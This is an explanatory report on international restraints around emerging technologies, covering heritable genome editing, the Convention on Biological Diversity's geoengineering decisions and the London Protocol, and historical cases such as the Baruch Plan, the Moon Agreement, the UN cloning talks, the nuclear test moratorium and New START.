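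These societies have an interest in restraint because their members develop treatments that edit cells in a patient's body without affecting descendants, and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against those treatments too. They also give up little, since their own work continues. These incentives make their promise believable but give them no power over companies whose whole business is embryos.

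The November statement sets conditions as well as a ten-year term. Under it, heritable editing would stay off limits until there is robust governance, a compelling medical need, and safety data from several generations of monkeys or other primates. Macaques take roughly four years to mature, so ten years would barely be enough to see an edited animal's grandchildren. If governments adopted both the term and the conditions, the term would probably end before the conditions were met.

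At least four American companies have taken an interest in editing embryos for pregnancies. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. According to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), couples with inherited diseases donate embryos to Origin, and its scientists take stem cells from the embryos to test which editing tools can correct the faults safely. Tie was once personally involved with He Jiankui but says he has no part in the company. She hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift its ban.

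Origin's laboratory work does not break the norm, because the company has not started a pregnancy. It plans to remove the safety objection and then argue that the ban has lost its purpose.

The science has moved somewhat in favour of editing embryos. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos faulty repair of these cuts can make a cell lose an entire chromosome. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. By July 2026 two teams had used it on human embryos and found fewer chromosome errors. Kathy Niakan's group at Cambridge studied a gene that guides early development. Dietrich Egli's group at Columbia University edited newly fertilised eggs at two genes, one that regulates cholesterol and one for the fetal form of haemoglobin. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who took no part in the work, told Hunt that six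 years earlier she had thought editing embryos "was a non-starter".

Egli described the progress as a few steps up a long stairway. Both teams still found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA, and both found embryos in which only some cells carried the edit. This second problem, called mosaicism, is hard to rule out because a laboratory can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. If the untested cells lacked the edit and later formed the liver, an edit meant to prevent liver disease might do nothing.

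### Why people who disagree support the same restraint

Nearly everyone accepts safety as an objection to editing heritable genes. Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics at the University of Chicago, points out that a trial of a pregnancy requires an actual pregnancy and a child. Opponents of solar geoengineering make a similar argument about outdoor trials, but it is weaker for gene editing, because animal studies and edited embryos can reveal much of the risk in advance, and an experiment on one family would not affect everyone as a change to the climate would. The first child would still bear any remaining risk.

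Descendants cannot consent to changes they will inherit. On its own, this objection would also count against ordinary reproduction, since nobody consents to being conceived or to the genes their parents pass on. It is stronger against edits that are risky or that serve the parents' wishes more than the child's health.

Other critics fear a new eugenics. Katie Hasson of the Center for Genetics and Society told NPR that some of the investors behind these companies have a vision of "mass-produced, genetically engineered humans". Undark reports that about 100 people met in Berkeley in June 2025 to discuss, among other things, making people smarter and stronger. Zoloth worries that poor children would have to compete with the edited children of the rich. This is less urgent because traits such as intelligence depend on a great many genes as well as on upbringing, and researchers do not know which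 combinations to change.

In a 2008 instruction on bioethics, the Catholic Church rejected heritable gene therapy partly because of the danger to the child and partly because it requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which the Church opposes anyway. Participants in South Africa's meeting raised the disability-rights concern that trying to prevent disease could turn into a search for the "best" baby and devalue people who live with genetic conditions. Embryo testing, which many countries that ban editing allow, raises the same concern.

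Supporters of going ahead point to families with inherited diseases. Nicole Ezra has a rare inherited condition that fills the digestive system with growths that can become cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. She and her husband obtained one healthy embryo after several rounds of IVF, but she miscarried. They donated three affected embryos to Origin and invested in the company. Tie argues that if editing proves safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it.

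Tie's claim that editing could help hundreds of millions of people is a large overestimate. Most couples at risk can already have IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. If both parents carry the gene for cystic fibrosis, for instance, each embryo has a 75 per cent chance of not having the disease. Editing is the only way to have a healthy biological child in the exceptionally rare cases where every embryo would inherit the disorder. For couples like the Ezras, it would mainly provide more usable embryos. That helps when each round of IVF yields only a few, but it is a weaker justification for exposing the child to an unknown risk.

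Donrich Thaldar, a lawyer at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, thinks South Africa's constitution protects the choice to edit heritable genes as part of reproductive autonomy, so the state would have to justify any restriction. Soni describes principles proposed by Thaldar and others, under which heritable editing would be "regulated, not banned" and parents would decide whether to use it once it was safe.

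Safety is the only objection that new evidence could remove. Marchant (2021), in *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing*, expects countries to diverge once the technique is safe, although all agree for now not to proceed. Darnovsky sees the national bans as a sign that a global agreement "could be within reach". Marchant's forecast seems more likely, because supporters of restraint have such different reasons for it.

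In November 2026 the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan made a new argument against the ban itself. They contend that molecular methods for reversing edits weaken the case for it, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers* (2026). If the methods worked, they would address the fear that a mistake would pass down a family forever. They would not help a child already harmed by a mistake, or answer the objections about eugenics and disability.

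### Has anyone done it again?

In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but no birth is known to have followed. NPR's account of the field in September 2026 mentions no edited children apart from those born from He Jiankui's experiment. The companies that also want to create edited children say they will wait for proof of safety and for permission.

The lack of news about further births is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. The world learned of the 2018 births largely because He Jiankui wanted credit for them. A private clinic with paying customers would have little need for scientific credit, and the families would have good reason to keep quiet. Charo, who co-chaired the 2017 committee, now fears "genome-editing tourism", in which couples travel to clinics in countries with looser rules. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable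 gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for international standards with credible oversight, which would address that gap.

Better tools will also make violations harder to detect. A base edit can give an embryo a variant that many people carry naturally, and a test of the child's DNA alone could not show that the variant came from editing. An investigator would need the parents' DNA as well, or an informant inside the clinic.

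## Does the Convention on Biological Diversity forbid geoengineering?

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), agreed in 1992, does not mention geoengineering. The restrictions come entirely from later decisions of the Conference of the Parties, which lack the legal force of the Oviedo Convention's rule against heritable genome editing.

### Reflecting sunlight and feeding algae

The best-known proposal is to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. After Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, sulphur droplets in the stratosphere cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Aircraft could imitate this by releasing sulphur dioxide or another material at an altitude of about 20 kilometres. A related idea, marine cloud brightening, is to spray fine sea salt into low clouds so that they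 reflect more light.

The particles fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If a programme offsetting one degree of warming stopped, most of that degree would return within about a decade, compared with the roughly quarter of a degree per decade that greenhouse gases cause now. The world would end up about as hot as if nobody had started, but plants, animals and farmers would have much less time to adjust. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock.

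Some researchers think the danger of suddenly stopping solar geoengineering is overstated. The particles would stay in the air for months, so an operator whose aircraft were grounded would have time to resume, and any other capable country would have a strong reason to take over. A stop would be dangerous only if something such as a world war kept every operator out of action for a year or more. A programme that offset only a tenth of a degree of warming could also stop without much harm. But someone would have to maintain the backup aircraft and the political agreement for as long as the programme lasted, which could be centuries because carbon dioxide stays in the air that long.

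In about a third of the ocean, microscopic algae have most of the nutrients they need but too little iron. Ocean fertilisation adds iron there so that the algae multiply and absorb carbon dioxide. Some of them sink when they die and carry carbon into the deep sea, but animals and bacteria consume most of them near the surface and release the carbon again. A large bloom could also use up oxygen, or nutrients that would have fed marine life elsewhere. Stopping fertilisation would not make temperatures jump, so the objection is mainly to the damage done while it continues.

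### The 2008 decision on iron

Companies began pursuing ocean fertilisation before governments had rules for it. In 2007 an American firm, Planktos, planned to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits, but it ran short of money and gave up early the next year. In May 2008, the CBD's parties met in Bonn and adopted decision IX/16 by consensus (ETC Group, 2024).

Part C of the decision "requests" parties and "urges" other governments to ensure that no ocean fertilisation takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and a global, transparent and effective system to control it. The only exception is for small scientific studies in coastal waters, which must first be assessed for their effects and may not be used to sell carbon offsets. Oceanographers objected that this exception was of little use, because the waters that lack iron are mostly far from land.

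The first test of the Bonn decision came within a year. In January 2009 a German research ship left Cape Town with a German and Indian team that planned to fertilise about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean. Germany's environment ministry protested that the experiment broke the decision, and the research ministry held it up for further assessments. These were favourable, and the team went ahead in the open ocean. Small crustaceans ate much of the resulting bloom, and little carbon sank. Although the decision had no legal force, it delayed a government-funded expedition by a couple of weeks.

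### What the 2010 wording asks for

In October 2010, in Nagoya, the parties extended the restraint to geoengineering in general through paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33. The paragraph is one long sentence, which the CBD secretariat reproduces.

The invitation to consider guidance is weaker than the 2008 wording, in which the parties "requested" restraint on ocean fertilisation. The phrase "according to national circumstances and priorities" also qualifies it. On a literal reading, a government that considered the guidance and then went ahead with geoengineering would have done what the parties invited it to do.

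A footnote provisionally defines geoengineering as technologies that deliberately reduce incoming sunlight, or increase the storage of carbon taken from the air, on a large scale that may affect biodiversity. The definition therefore covers both stratospheric particles and methods of removing carbon dioxide. Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, thinks grouping them is misleading, because they carry different risks and carbon removal is advancing much faster. She attended the 2024 conference for a group that promotes public deliberation on solar geoengineering.

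Besides the two "until" conditions, on the science and on the wider risks, the restraint applies "in the absence of" global control and regulatory mechanisms. If governments created such a mechanism, the paragraph could be read as no longer applying, even if the science was still poor. On a stricter reading, the restraint lasts until all the conditions are met. The difference has no practical effect for now. ETC Group's *Protect coastal and marine biodiversity from geoengineering* argues that none of the conditions is in place, and the parties noted in 2012 that there was no adequate control mechanism.

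The exception for small studies probably covers monitored outdoor trials, although it gives no figure for "small" and the parties did not define the "controlled setting" it requires. The term is unlikely to mean only a laboratory, which would put every outdoor experiment under the restraint. Researchers must first assess the effects on the environment, which would hardly be necessary for work indoors, and the paragraph is meant to be consistent with the 2008 decision, which allowed studies at sea.

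The footnote also makes the exception seem unnecessary, because if only large-scale technologies count as geoengineering, small studies need no exemption. One way to reconcile them is to read "large scale" as describing the technology's intended use. A small trial of a planet-cooling method would then be covered unless it qualified as research. But a company could reasonably argue that such a trial is too small to be covered.

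The parties have returned to the subject several times:

| Year and decision | What the parties did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, IX/16 | Requested that no ocean fertilisation take place until conditions are met | First restraint, on one technique |
| 2010, X/33 | Invited governments to consider guidance against geoengineering | Covers sunlight reflection and large-scale carbon removal |
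| 2012, XI/20 | Reaffirmed the 2010 paragraph | Asked parties to report what they had done about it |
| 2016, XIII/14 | Reaffirmed it again | Noted that few had reported, and asked for more research |
| 2024, 16/22 | Reaffirmed all of these | Urged parties to ensure that they are implemented |

### A moratorium that may not bind

Campaigners call the 2010 decision a de facto moratorium because nearly every government accepted it and nobody has met its conditions. HOME Alliance's *A Big Win* (2024), a press release from a network of almost 200 organisations, often leaves out "de facto".

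Most lawyers who doubt that the decision is binding first cite the convention itself. It allows the Conference of the Parties to review how states carry out their duties and to adopt protocols and amendments that states must then ratify, but not to create new duties by decision. The parties seem to have understood this. In 2010 they asked for a study of gaps in regulation while noting that new mechanisms "may not be best placed" under the convention, and in 2012 they recorded that there was no common understanding of where to put such mechanisms.

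The decision could still have some legal effect. In a 2014 whaling case, the International Court of Justice held that resolutions adopted by consensus may help in interpreting a treaty, even if they are only recommendations. A court could therefore use the 2010 paragraph to interpret the CBD's binding articles, such as Article 14 on assessing environmental impacts. Customary law also obliges states not to cause serious harm to their neighbours. But the 2016 decision, published on the UN's treaty portal InforMEA as *Climate-related geoengineering*, repeats the parties' view that such rules form "an incomplete basis for global regulation".

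The parties do not seem to treat the paragraph as an obligation. When the secretariat asked in 2013 and 2015 what they had done to carry it out, only Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia replied. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, since few countries had any geoengineering to restrain.

Pacific island states raised the subject again at COP 16 in Cali in 2024, because they were alarmed by a growing number of outdoor experiments. ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) says the result went further than the 2010 decision because the parties "urged" each other to ensure implementation. The verb is stronger, but the provisions to be implemented include an invitation to consider guidance, which the parties left unchanged.

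COP 17, held in Yerevan in October 2026, is unlikely to have adopted a separate decision on geoengineering, but its climate text may contain a paragraph on it, as the 2024 decision on biodiversity and climate change did. None of the recommendations that governments prepared in August, listed in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026), is devoted to geoengineering, and neither is any of the Yerevan decisions listed in the Indian magazine Down To Earth. Delegates were still discussing climate policy a week before the end, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) lists biodiversity and climate change among the subjects of negotiation and reports that governments then approved all the major texts. If the climate text does not mention geoengineering, the earlier decisions stand, because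 none of them has an end date.

### The binding amendment and the failed resolutions

Governments have written a binding rule on ocean fertilisation under a different agreement, the London Protocol of 1996, which restricts the dumping of waste at sea. Placing material in the sea for a purpose other than disposal does not count as dumping under the protocol, unless it conflicts with the protocol's aims. Iron spread to feed algae is not being disposed of, so it was unclear whether the protocol applied. In 2008 the parties first agreed, in a non-binding resolution, that states should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research.

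In October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, adopted an amendment that would make limits on marine geoengineering legally binding. It would forbid states to allow anyone to place material in the sea for the kinds of marine geoengineering that it lists, unless the list provides for a permit. So far it lists only ocean fertilisation, and only research can get a permit. The parties can add other techniques later.

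The amendment takes effect only once two-thirds of the protocol's parties, about 36 states, have accepted it. By 2022 six had done so: the United Kingdom, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. No large opposing bloc formed, but most governments have had little reason to spend parliamentary time on an activity that almost nobody was carrying out. Meanwhile the parties have gone back to issuing statements. ETC Group quotes one warning that four other marine techniques could have effects that are "widespread, long-lasting or severe".

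The United Nations Environment Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, has achieved even less. In 2019 Switzerland and several other countries proposed that the UN Environment Programme assess the state of geoengineering and the options for governing it. The United States and Saudi Arabia objected, partly because they preferred to leave the subject to the UN's climate science panel, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

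Switzerland tried again in February 2024, proposing an expert group on solar geoengineering. Negotiators reduced the proposal to collecting information, but African states, supported by several Latin American and Pacific countries, feared that even this would legitimize the technology. They wanted the text to commit governments to precaution or non-use, which the United States, Saudi Arabia and others would not accept. Switzerland withdrew this draft too.

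Eight months later, the parties to the biodiversity convention reaffirmed its restraint on geoengineering by consensus. The proposals in Nairobi had been much less restrictive, since neither an assessment nor a database would have prohibited anything. But they were new, and governments had to decide whether more knowledge was a step towards using the technology. In Cali, governments could repeat wording from 2010 that supporters of research and supporters of a ban had both come to accept.

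### Why consensus was possible

The 2010 agreement has three plausible explanations: the text was not binding, no government had a geoengineering programme to give up, and the United States had no vote.

There is good evidence that the text's weak legal force helped it win agreement. The parties chose a weaker verb than in 2008, added the reference to national circumstances, and avoided saying that the CBD should regulate the subject. The slow progress of the London amendment also suggests that a binding text would have attracted far fewer states. But weak legal force was not enough on its own, since the resolutions that failed in 2019 and 2024 were also non-binding.

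The absence of geoengineering programmes probably mattered more. In 2012 the parties noted that no geoengineering approach met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability, so no government was giving up something it could already use. The clearest sign of this in the text is the footnote's definition of geoengineering, which excludes equipment that captures carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the air. Many governments and oil companies were investing in that equipment. The text also exempts small-scale research, which some parties were funding.

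Australian scientists had been spraying seawater into the air over the Great Barrier Reef since 2020, with public funding, to test whether brighter clouds could protect the coral. Australia could still join the consensus in Cali in 2024 because it could describe these trials as small and controlled.

The absence of the United States only partly explains why the CBD's parties reached consensus on geoengineering. The United States helped to block the 2019 resolution and might have resisted the CBD paragraph if it had been a party. But other countries could still have blocked consensus, and none did, including Saudi Arabia, which is a party and opposed the Swiss proposals in Nairobi. American diplomats can also speak at CBD meetings as observers.

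### What has gone ahead anyway

In 2012 a company working with a Haida village on Canada's Pacific coast spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the ocean, hoping to bring back salmon and earn carbon credits. This was far more iron than any scientific experiment had used. Canada was a party to both the CBD and the London Protocol and had accepted their restraints on ocean fertilisation, but officials began to investigate only after the company had spread the iron.

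In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide over Mexico, too little to affect the climate, and began selling "cooling credits". The launches could hardly have qualified as research under the 2010 exception, because they had no prior environmental assessment and involved little scientific measurement. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such experiments, citing the CBD moratorium even though it is not legally binding.

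Stardust, a company founded by Israeli scientists, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particle and the means of dispersing it. It says it will deploy the particle only if governments ask it to. Its investors will profit only if some government does ask, so they have a financial interest in ending the restraint. No private interest of this kind existed in 2010.

The United Kingdom is a party to the CBD, and in 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding research on cooling the climate, including some outdoor experiments. One project would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere on a balloon and bring them back, and the agency requires an environmental assessment beforehand. If "controlled setting" is read to allow outdoor work, the exception was meant for trials like this. Geoengineering Monitor's *New ETC Group briefing for delegates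 at SBSTTA 26*, a page on a campaign website, overstates the case when it calls the agency's work a "direct contravention" of international moratoria. Campaigners have a stronger argument when they complain that no one outside the British government decides whether the conditions have been met.

Some of the strictest laws against geoengineering are in the United States, which is not a party to the convention. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 prohibited the release of substances into the air to change the weather, the temperature or the amount of sunlight, and Florida made it a crime. The CBD had little influence on these laws. Many of their supporters believe an unfounded conspiracy theory that aircraft are already spraying the population with chemicals. The bans would still stop a real geoengineering experiment, but only within each state's borders.

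### Does the restraint prevent useful research?

Some scientists argue that the norm keeps people from learning about a technology they may one day need. If warming became catastrophic, a desperate government might spray particles without knowing how they behave, and earlier tests would make that less dangerous. Research can also produce evidence against a technique. The German and Indian expedition of 2009, which the environment ministry had wanted to stop, weakened the case for ocean fertilisation by showing how little carbon sank.

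Scientists have done very little outdoor geoengineering research since 2009. By then they had run about a dozen experiments adding iron to the sea, but they ran no more for over a decade. Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over Sweden in 2021 to test equipment, without releasing any particles. The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled it after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, stopped researchers from spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier.

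The 2010 decision probably played only a minor part in stopping these experiments. Its exception would have allowed the Swedish flight, and Alameda is in the United States, which has not joined the convention. Disappointing results and cautious funders also help to explain why the iron experiments stopped. The parties asked for more research in 2016 and again in 2024. Hassan reads the CBD's approach as permitting limited, controlled studies, and she thinks any discussion of the risks should weigh them against the known harm that warming does to species. The decision could still discourage research indirectly, because opponents who call it a moratorium seldom mention the exception, and a university or local council may not check.

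Opponents also object on grounds that do not depend on the wording. Silvia Ribeiro, who spoke for the HOME Alliance in Cali, argues that promoting these techniques gives high-emitting countries and industries an excuse to carry on as usual. Experiments also create careers, patents and companies, which give people a stake in continuing the work, as Stardust's funding illustrates. These concerns are a reason to keep commercial developers out of the research and to publish the results, and the 2008 decision did exclude commercial use. They are a weaker reason to stop the experiments altogether, because governments have been slow to cut emissions even without geoengineering as an excuse.

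They were slow again in November 2026, when the UN climate conference in Antalya closed without agreeing its main decision. Two days later, the University of Amsterdam published its researchers' case for non-use. People who want more research can point to the conference's failure as a sign that the world may need an emergency measure, while those who want a ban can ask why governments that cannot agree on fossil fuels should be trusted to control the planet's temperature for centuries.

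## Which attempts at restraint failed, were broken or lapsed?

Successful agreements alone cannot show what makes agreement possible. Having nothing to dismantle may help rivals agree, but it is not enough. Neither superpower had a missile base in Antarctica or a bomb in orbit when it promised not to have one. But nobody had mined the moon when governments wrote rules for mining it in 1979, and the main space powers stayed out of that agreement. Nobody had cloned a human being when governments began to discuss a ban in 2001, and those talks ended without a treaty.

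Washington and Moscow never agreed on the Baruch Plan of 1946. Their halt to nuclear tests lasted less than three years, and a treaty they signed to limit long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Most of the world's governments took part in the talks on the moon and on cloning, and they did not divide along Cold War lines. All six attempts reached public negotiations. Proposals abandoned inside a ministry leave fewer records, so the failures historians can study may not be typical.

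### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the United Nations set up a twelve-member commission to find ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. The American proposal began as a report by consultants to the State Department, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspection alone would be too weak, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. In case the agreement broke down, they proposed spreading the plants among several countries so that no single state could seize them all.

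Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he pointed out that international ownership would make cheating easier to spot, because if only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else running one would be a warning.

The consultants had left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days after he presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own.

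| | Baruch's proposal | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Survey of uranium and thorium, including Soviet supplies | Ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposed of once international control was working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Control | An authority owning or managing all dangerous plants | A committee under the Security Council |
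| Punishment | International, "immediate, swift, and sure" | Left to each country's own laws |
| Veto | None on punishment | Kept |

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on which should make concessions first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have disclosed its uranium supplies at the start, while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have stopped partway through after giving up very little. Gromyko's plan, by contrast, would have required the United States to destroy its arsenal before anyone had checked whether the Soviet Union was building one.

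A better sequence would probably not have saved the talks. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, finds that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. In November 1946 Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, after Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for lacking it. This does not mean either man wanted a deal, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

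The United States was no more flexible. It was bringing its soldiers home from Europe, where Soviet troops remained, and relied on the bomb to make up the difference. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American government had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough.

Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which was probably the least important issue. The only real penalty for a great power that built bombs illegally would have been the threat of war, which the United States could make without the Security Council's approval.

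At the end of December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a rejection because Moscow could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons, up from fewer than 20 in 1947.

One useful idea from the plan survived in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The agency does not own the world's nuclear plants, but its inspectors are meant to give early warning if a state diverts material to weapons. A chapter in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of readings, traces this principle to the consultants' report.

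Unlike the Antarctic and space agreements, the Baruch Plan had to deal with a weapon that one rival already had and the other was determined to get. Even if the United States had honestly disarmed, its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept a ban that preserved that advantage.

### The Moon Agreement of 1979

The Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming territory on the moon but does not settle whether they may dig up and sell its resources. The Moon Agreement was an attempt to settle this. Its Article 11 calls the moon's natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and commits the parties to set up an international mining regime when mining is "about to become feasible". The regime would have to share the benefits fairly and give special consideration to developing countries.

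The Moon Agreement did not clearly forbid mining before rules for it were set, and American negotiators maintained that it imposed no moratorium. The L-5 Society, an American group that promoted settlements in space, replied that no company would invest without knowing the rules. The society lobbied against the agreement, and the United States never signed it, although American diplomats had helped write it.

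The UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement without a vote in December 1979. It needed only five ratifications and entered into force in July 1984. Unlike the Outer Space Treaty, it did not require ratification by the superpowers, so it could take effect without binding any country likely to reach the moon.

By early 2024 the 1979 Moon Agreement had 17 parties, including Australia, the Netherlands, Mexico and Pakistan. The United States, Russia and China have never signed it, and France and India signed but did not ratify. Saudi Arabia became the first party to leave, in January 2024. It had given notice a year earlier, six months after joining the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring the moon. Signatories of the accords affirm that extracting resources does not in itself amount to claiming territory. A 2015 American law already lets citizens own what they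 mine in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws.

The Moon Agreement most likely failed because it would have required a few states to give up something potentially valuable for the benefit of all the others. The same states had readily given up bombs in orbit, which were of little use to them. But mining the Moon might one day be profitable, and they would have had to accept a duty to share before they knew the terms. This does not explain why most developing countries, which stood to gain, also stayed out. They may have seen little point in a right to share in mining by countries that had not joined. Mining was also such a distant prospect in 1979 that no government had much reason to hurry.

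### The United Nations and human cloning

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies, and hardly any government objected to the aim. The difficulty was that cloning to produce a baby and cloning for research begin the same way. A scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell and prompts the egg to develop into an embryo. If the embryo is transferred to a womb, it might become a baby with nearly the same genes as the donor of the cell. A researcher can instead take stem cells from the embryo after a few days, which destroys it.

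The United States, Costa Rica and many Catholic countries wanted to ban both cloning babies and cloning embryos for research. They argued that a treaty against cloning babies alone would implicitly approve creating embryos to destroy them. Britain already allowed research cloning under licence and would not give it up. A group led by Belgium proposed a compromise that would ban cloning babies but let each country prohibit, suspend or regulate the research. Supporters of a total ban rejected it for the same reason.

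In November 2003 a UN General Assembly committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question of a treaty on human cloning. A year later governments gave up on a treaty and agreed to write a declaration instead. The General Assembly adopted it in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that thought research cloning was compatible with human dignity could read the declaration as not covering it. Britain, China, France, Japan and India still voted against the text, and British diplomats said that it would not affect stem cell research in Britain.

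The vote did not follow the usual alliances, with the United States and Germany in favour and Britain, France and China opposed. No state feared that another would gain a military advantage by cloning people. The treaty negotiations failed because the states that cared most about protecting embryos preferred no treaty to a narrow one. Opponents of heritable genome editing have so far avoided this split by calling for restraint "at this time" and leaving laboratory research largely alone.

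The ban on cloning babies seems to have held even though negotiations for a treaty failed. A company linked to a religious movement claimed a birth in December 2002 but never offered proof, and nobody has made a credible claim since. National laws probably helped, as did the poor results in animals, where most cloned embryos die and many survivors are unhealthy, and the fact that few people wanted a cloned child.

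### The halt to nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain went ahead with tests they were about to begin. That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and reported that a worldwide network of about 170 control posts could detect most explosions. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open, and Britain made the same offer. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing in the autumn, exploded two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped.

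The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 rested on separate promises with different terms, not a joint document. Eisenhower let his formal commitment lapse at the end of 1959, declaring the United States free to test but promising to give notice first. The Soviet government had said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France had promised nothing and exploded its first bomb in February 1960, which let Moscow argue that a Western power was already testing.

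Meanwhile the treaty talks stalled over underground tests. New American data showed these were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and one American physicist calculated that a bomb set off in a very large cavity would produce a much weaker signal. Washington therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, but Moscow regarded frequent visits as spying.

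In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for new tests. On 31 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. It carried out more than fifty tests by early November, including the largest nuclear test ever, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests in April 1962.

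The Soviet Union broke no treaty by resuming tests, and the United States had already formally released itself from its promise. But the United States had still not tested, and the speed of the Soviet series showed how much a state could prepare while observing a halt. Kennedy said in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He also complained that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on tests that might never take place, so he thought a pause wore down an open country's readiness faster than a closed one's.

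The moratorium probably ended because Soviet leaders came to value testing more than the goodwill they would lose. They wanted to test larger warheads and look strong over Berlin, and the arrangement set no penalty for resuming.

Two years later, governments agreed on a test ban by leaving out underground tests, which they could not check from outside. By 1963 the United States had reduced its demand for inspections from about 20 a year to seven, and the Soviet Union had offered three, but the two sides then dropped the issue. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, negotiated in Moscow in less than two weeks that July, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. In June Kennedy had announced that the United States would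 not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. That halt also had no inspectors, but a violation would have been hard to hide.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, a major reason the public had objected to testing, but did much less to slow the development of weapons. The United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 tests underground, and France and China refused to sign and later tested in the atmosphere. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but none of the three original parties has done so.

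### New START and what replaced it

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side's deployed long-range nuclear warheads at 1,550 and its deployed missiles and bombers at 700. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). In 2021 the two governments used the only extension the treaty permitted, moving its end date to February 2026.

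Inspections under New START stopped six years before the treaty's limits expired. The United States and Russia paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in August 2022. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect its numerical limits (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). An American compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times in 2024, but American officials could not be more certain without inspections.

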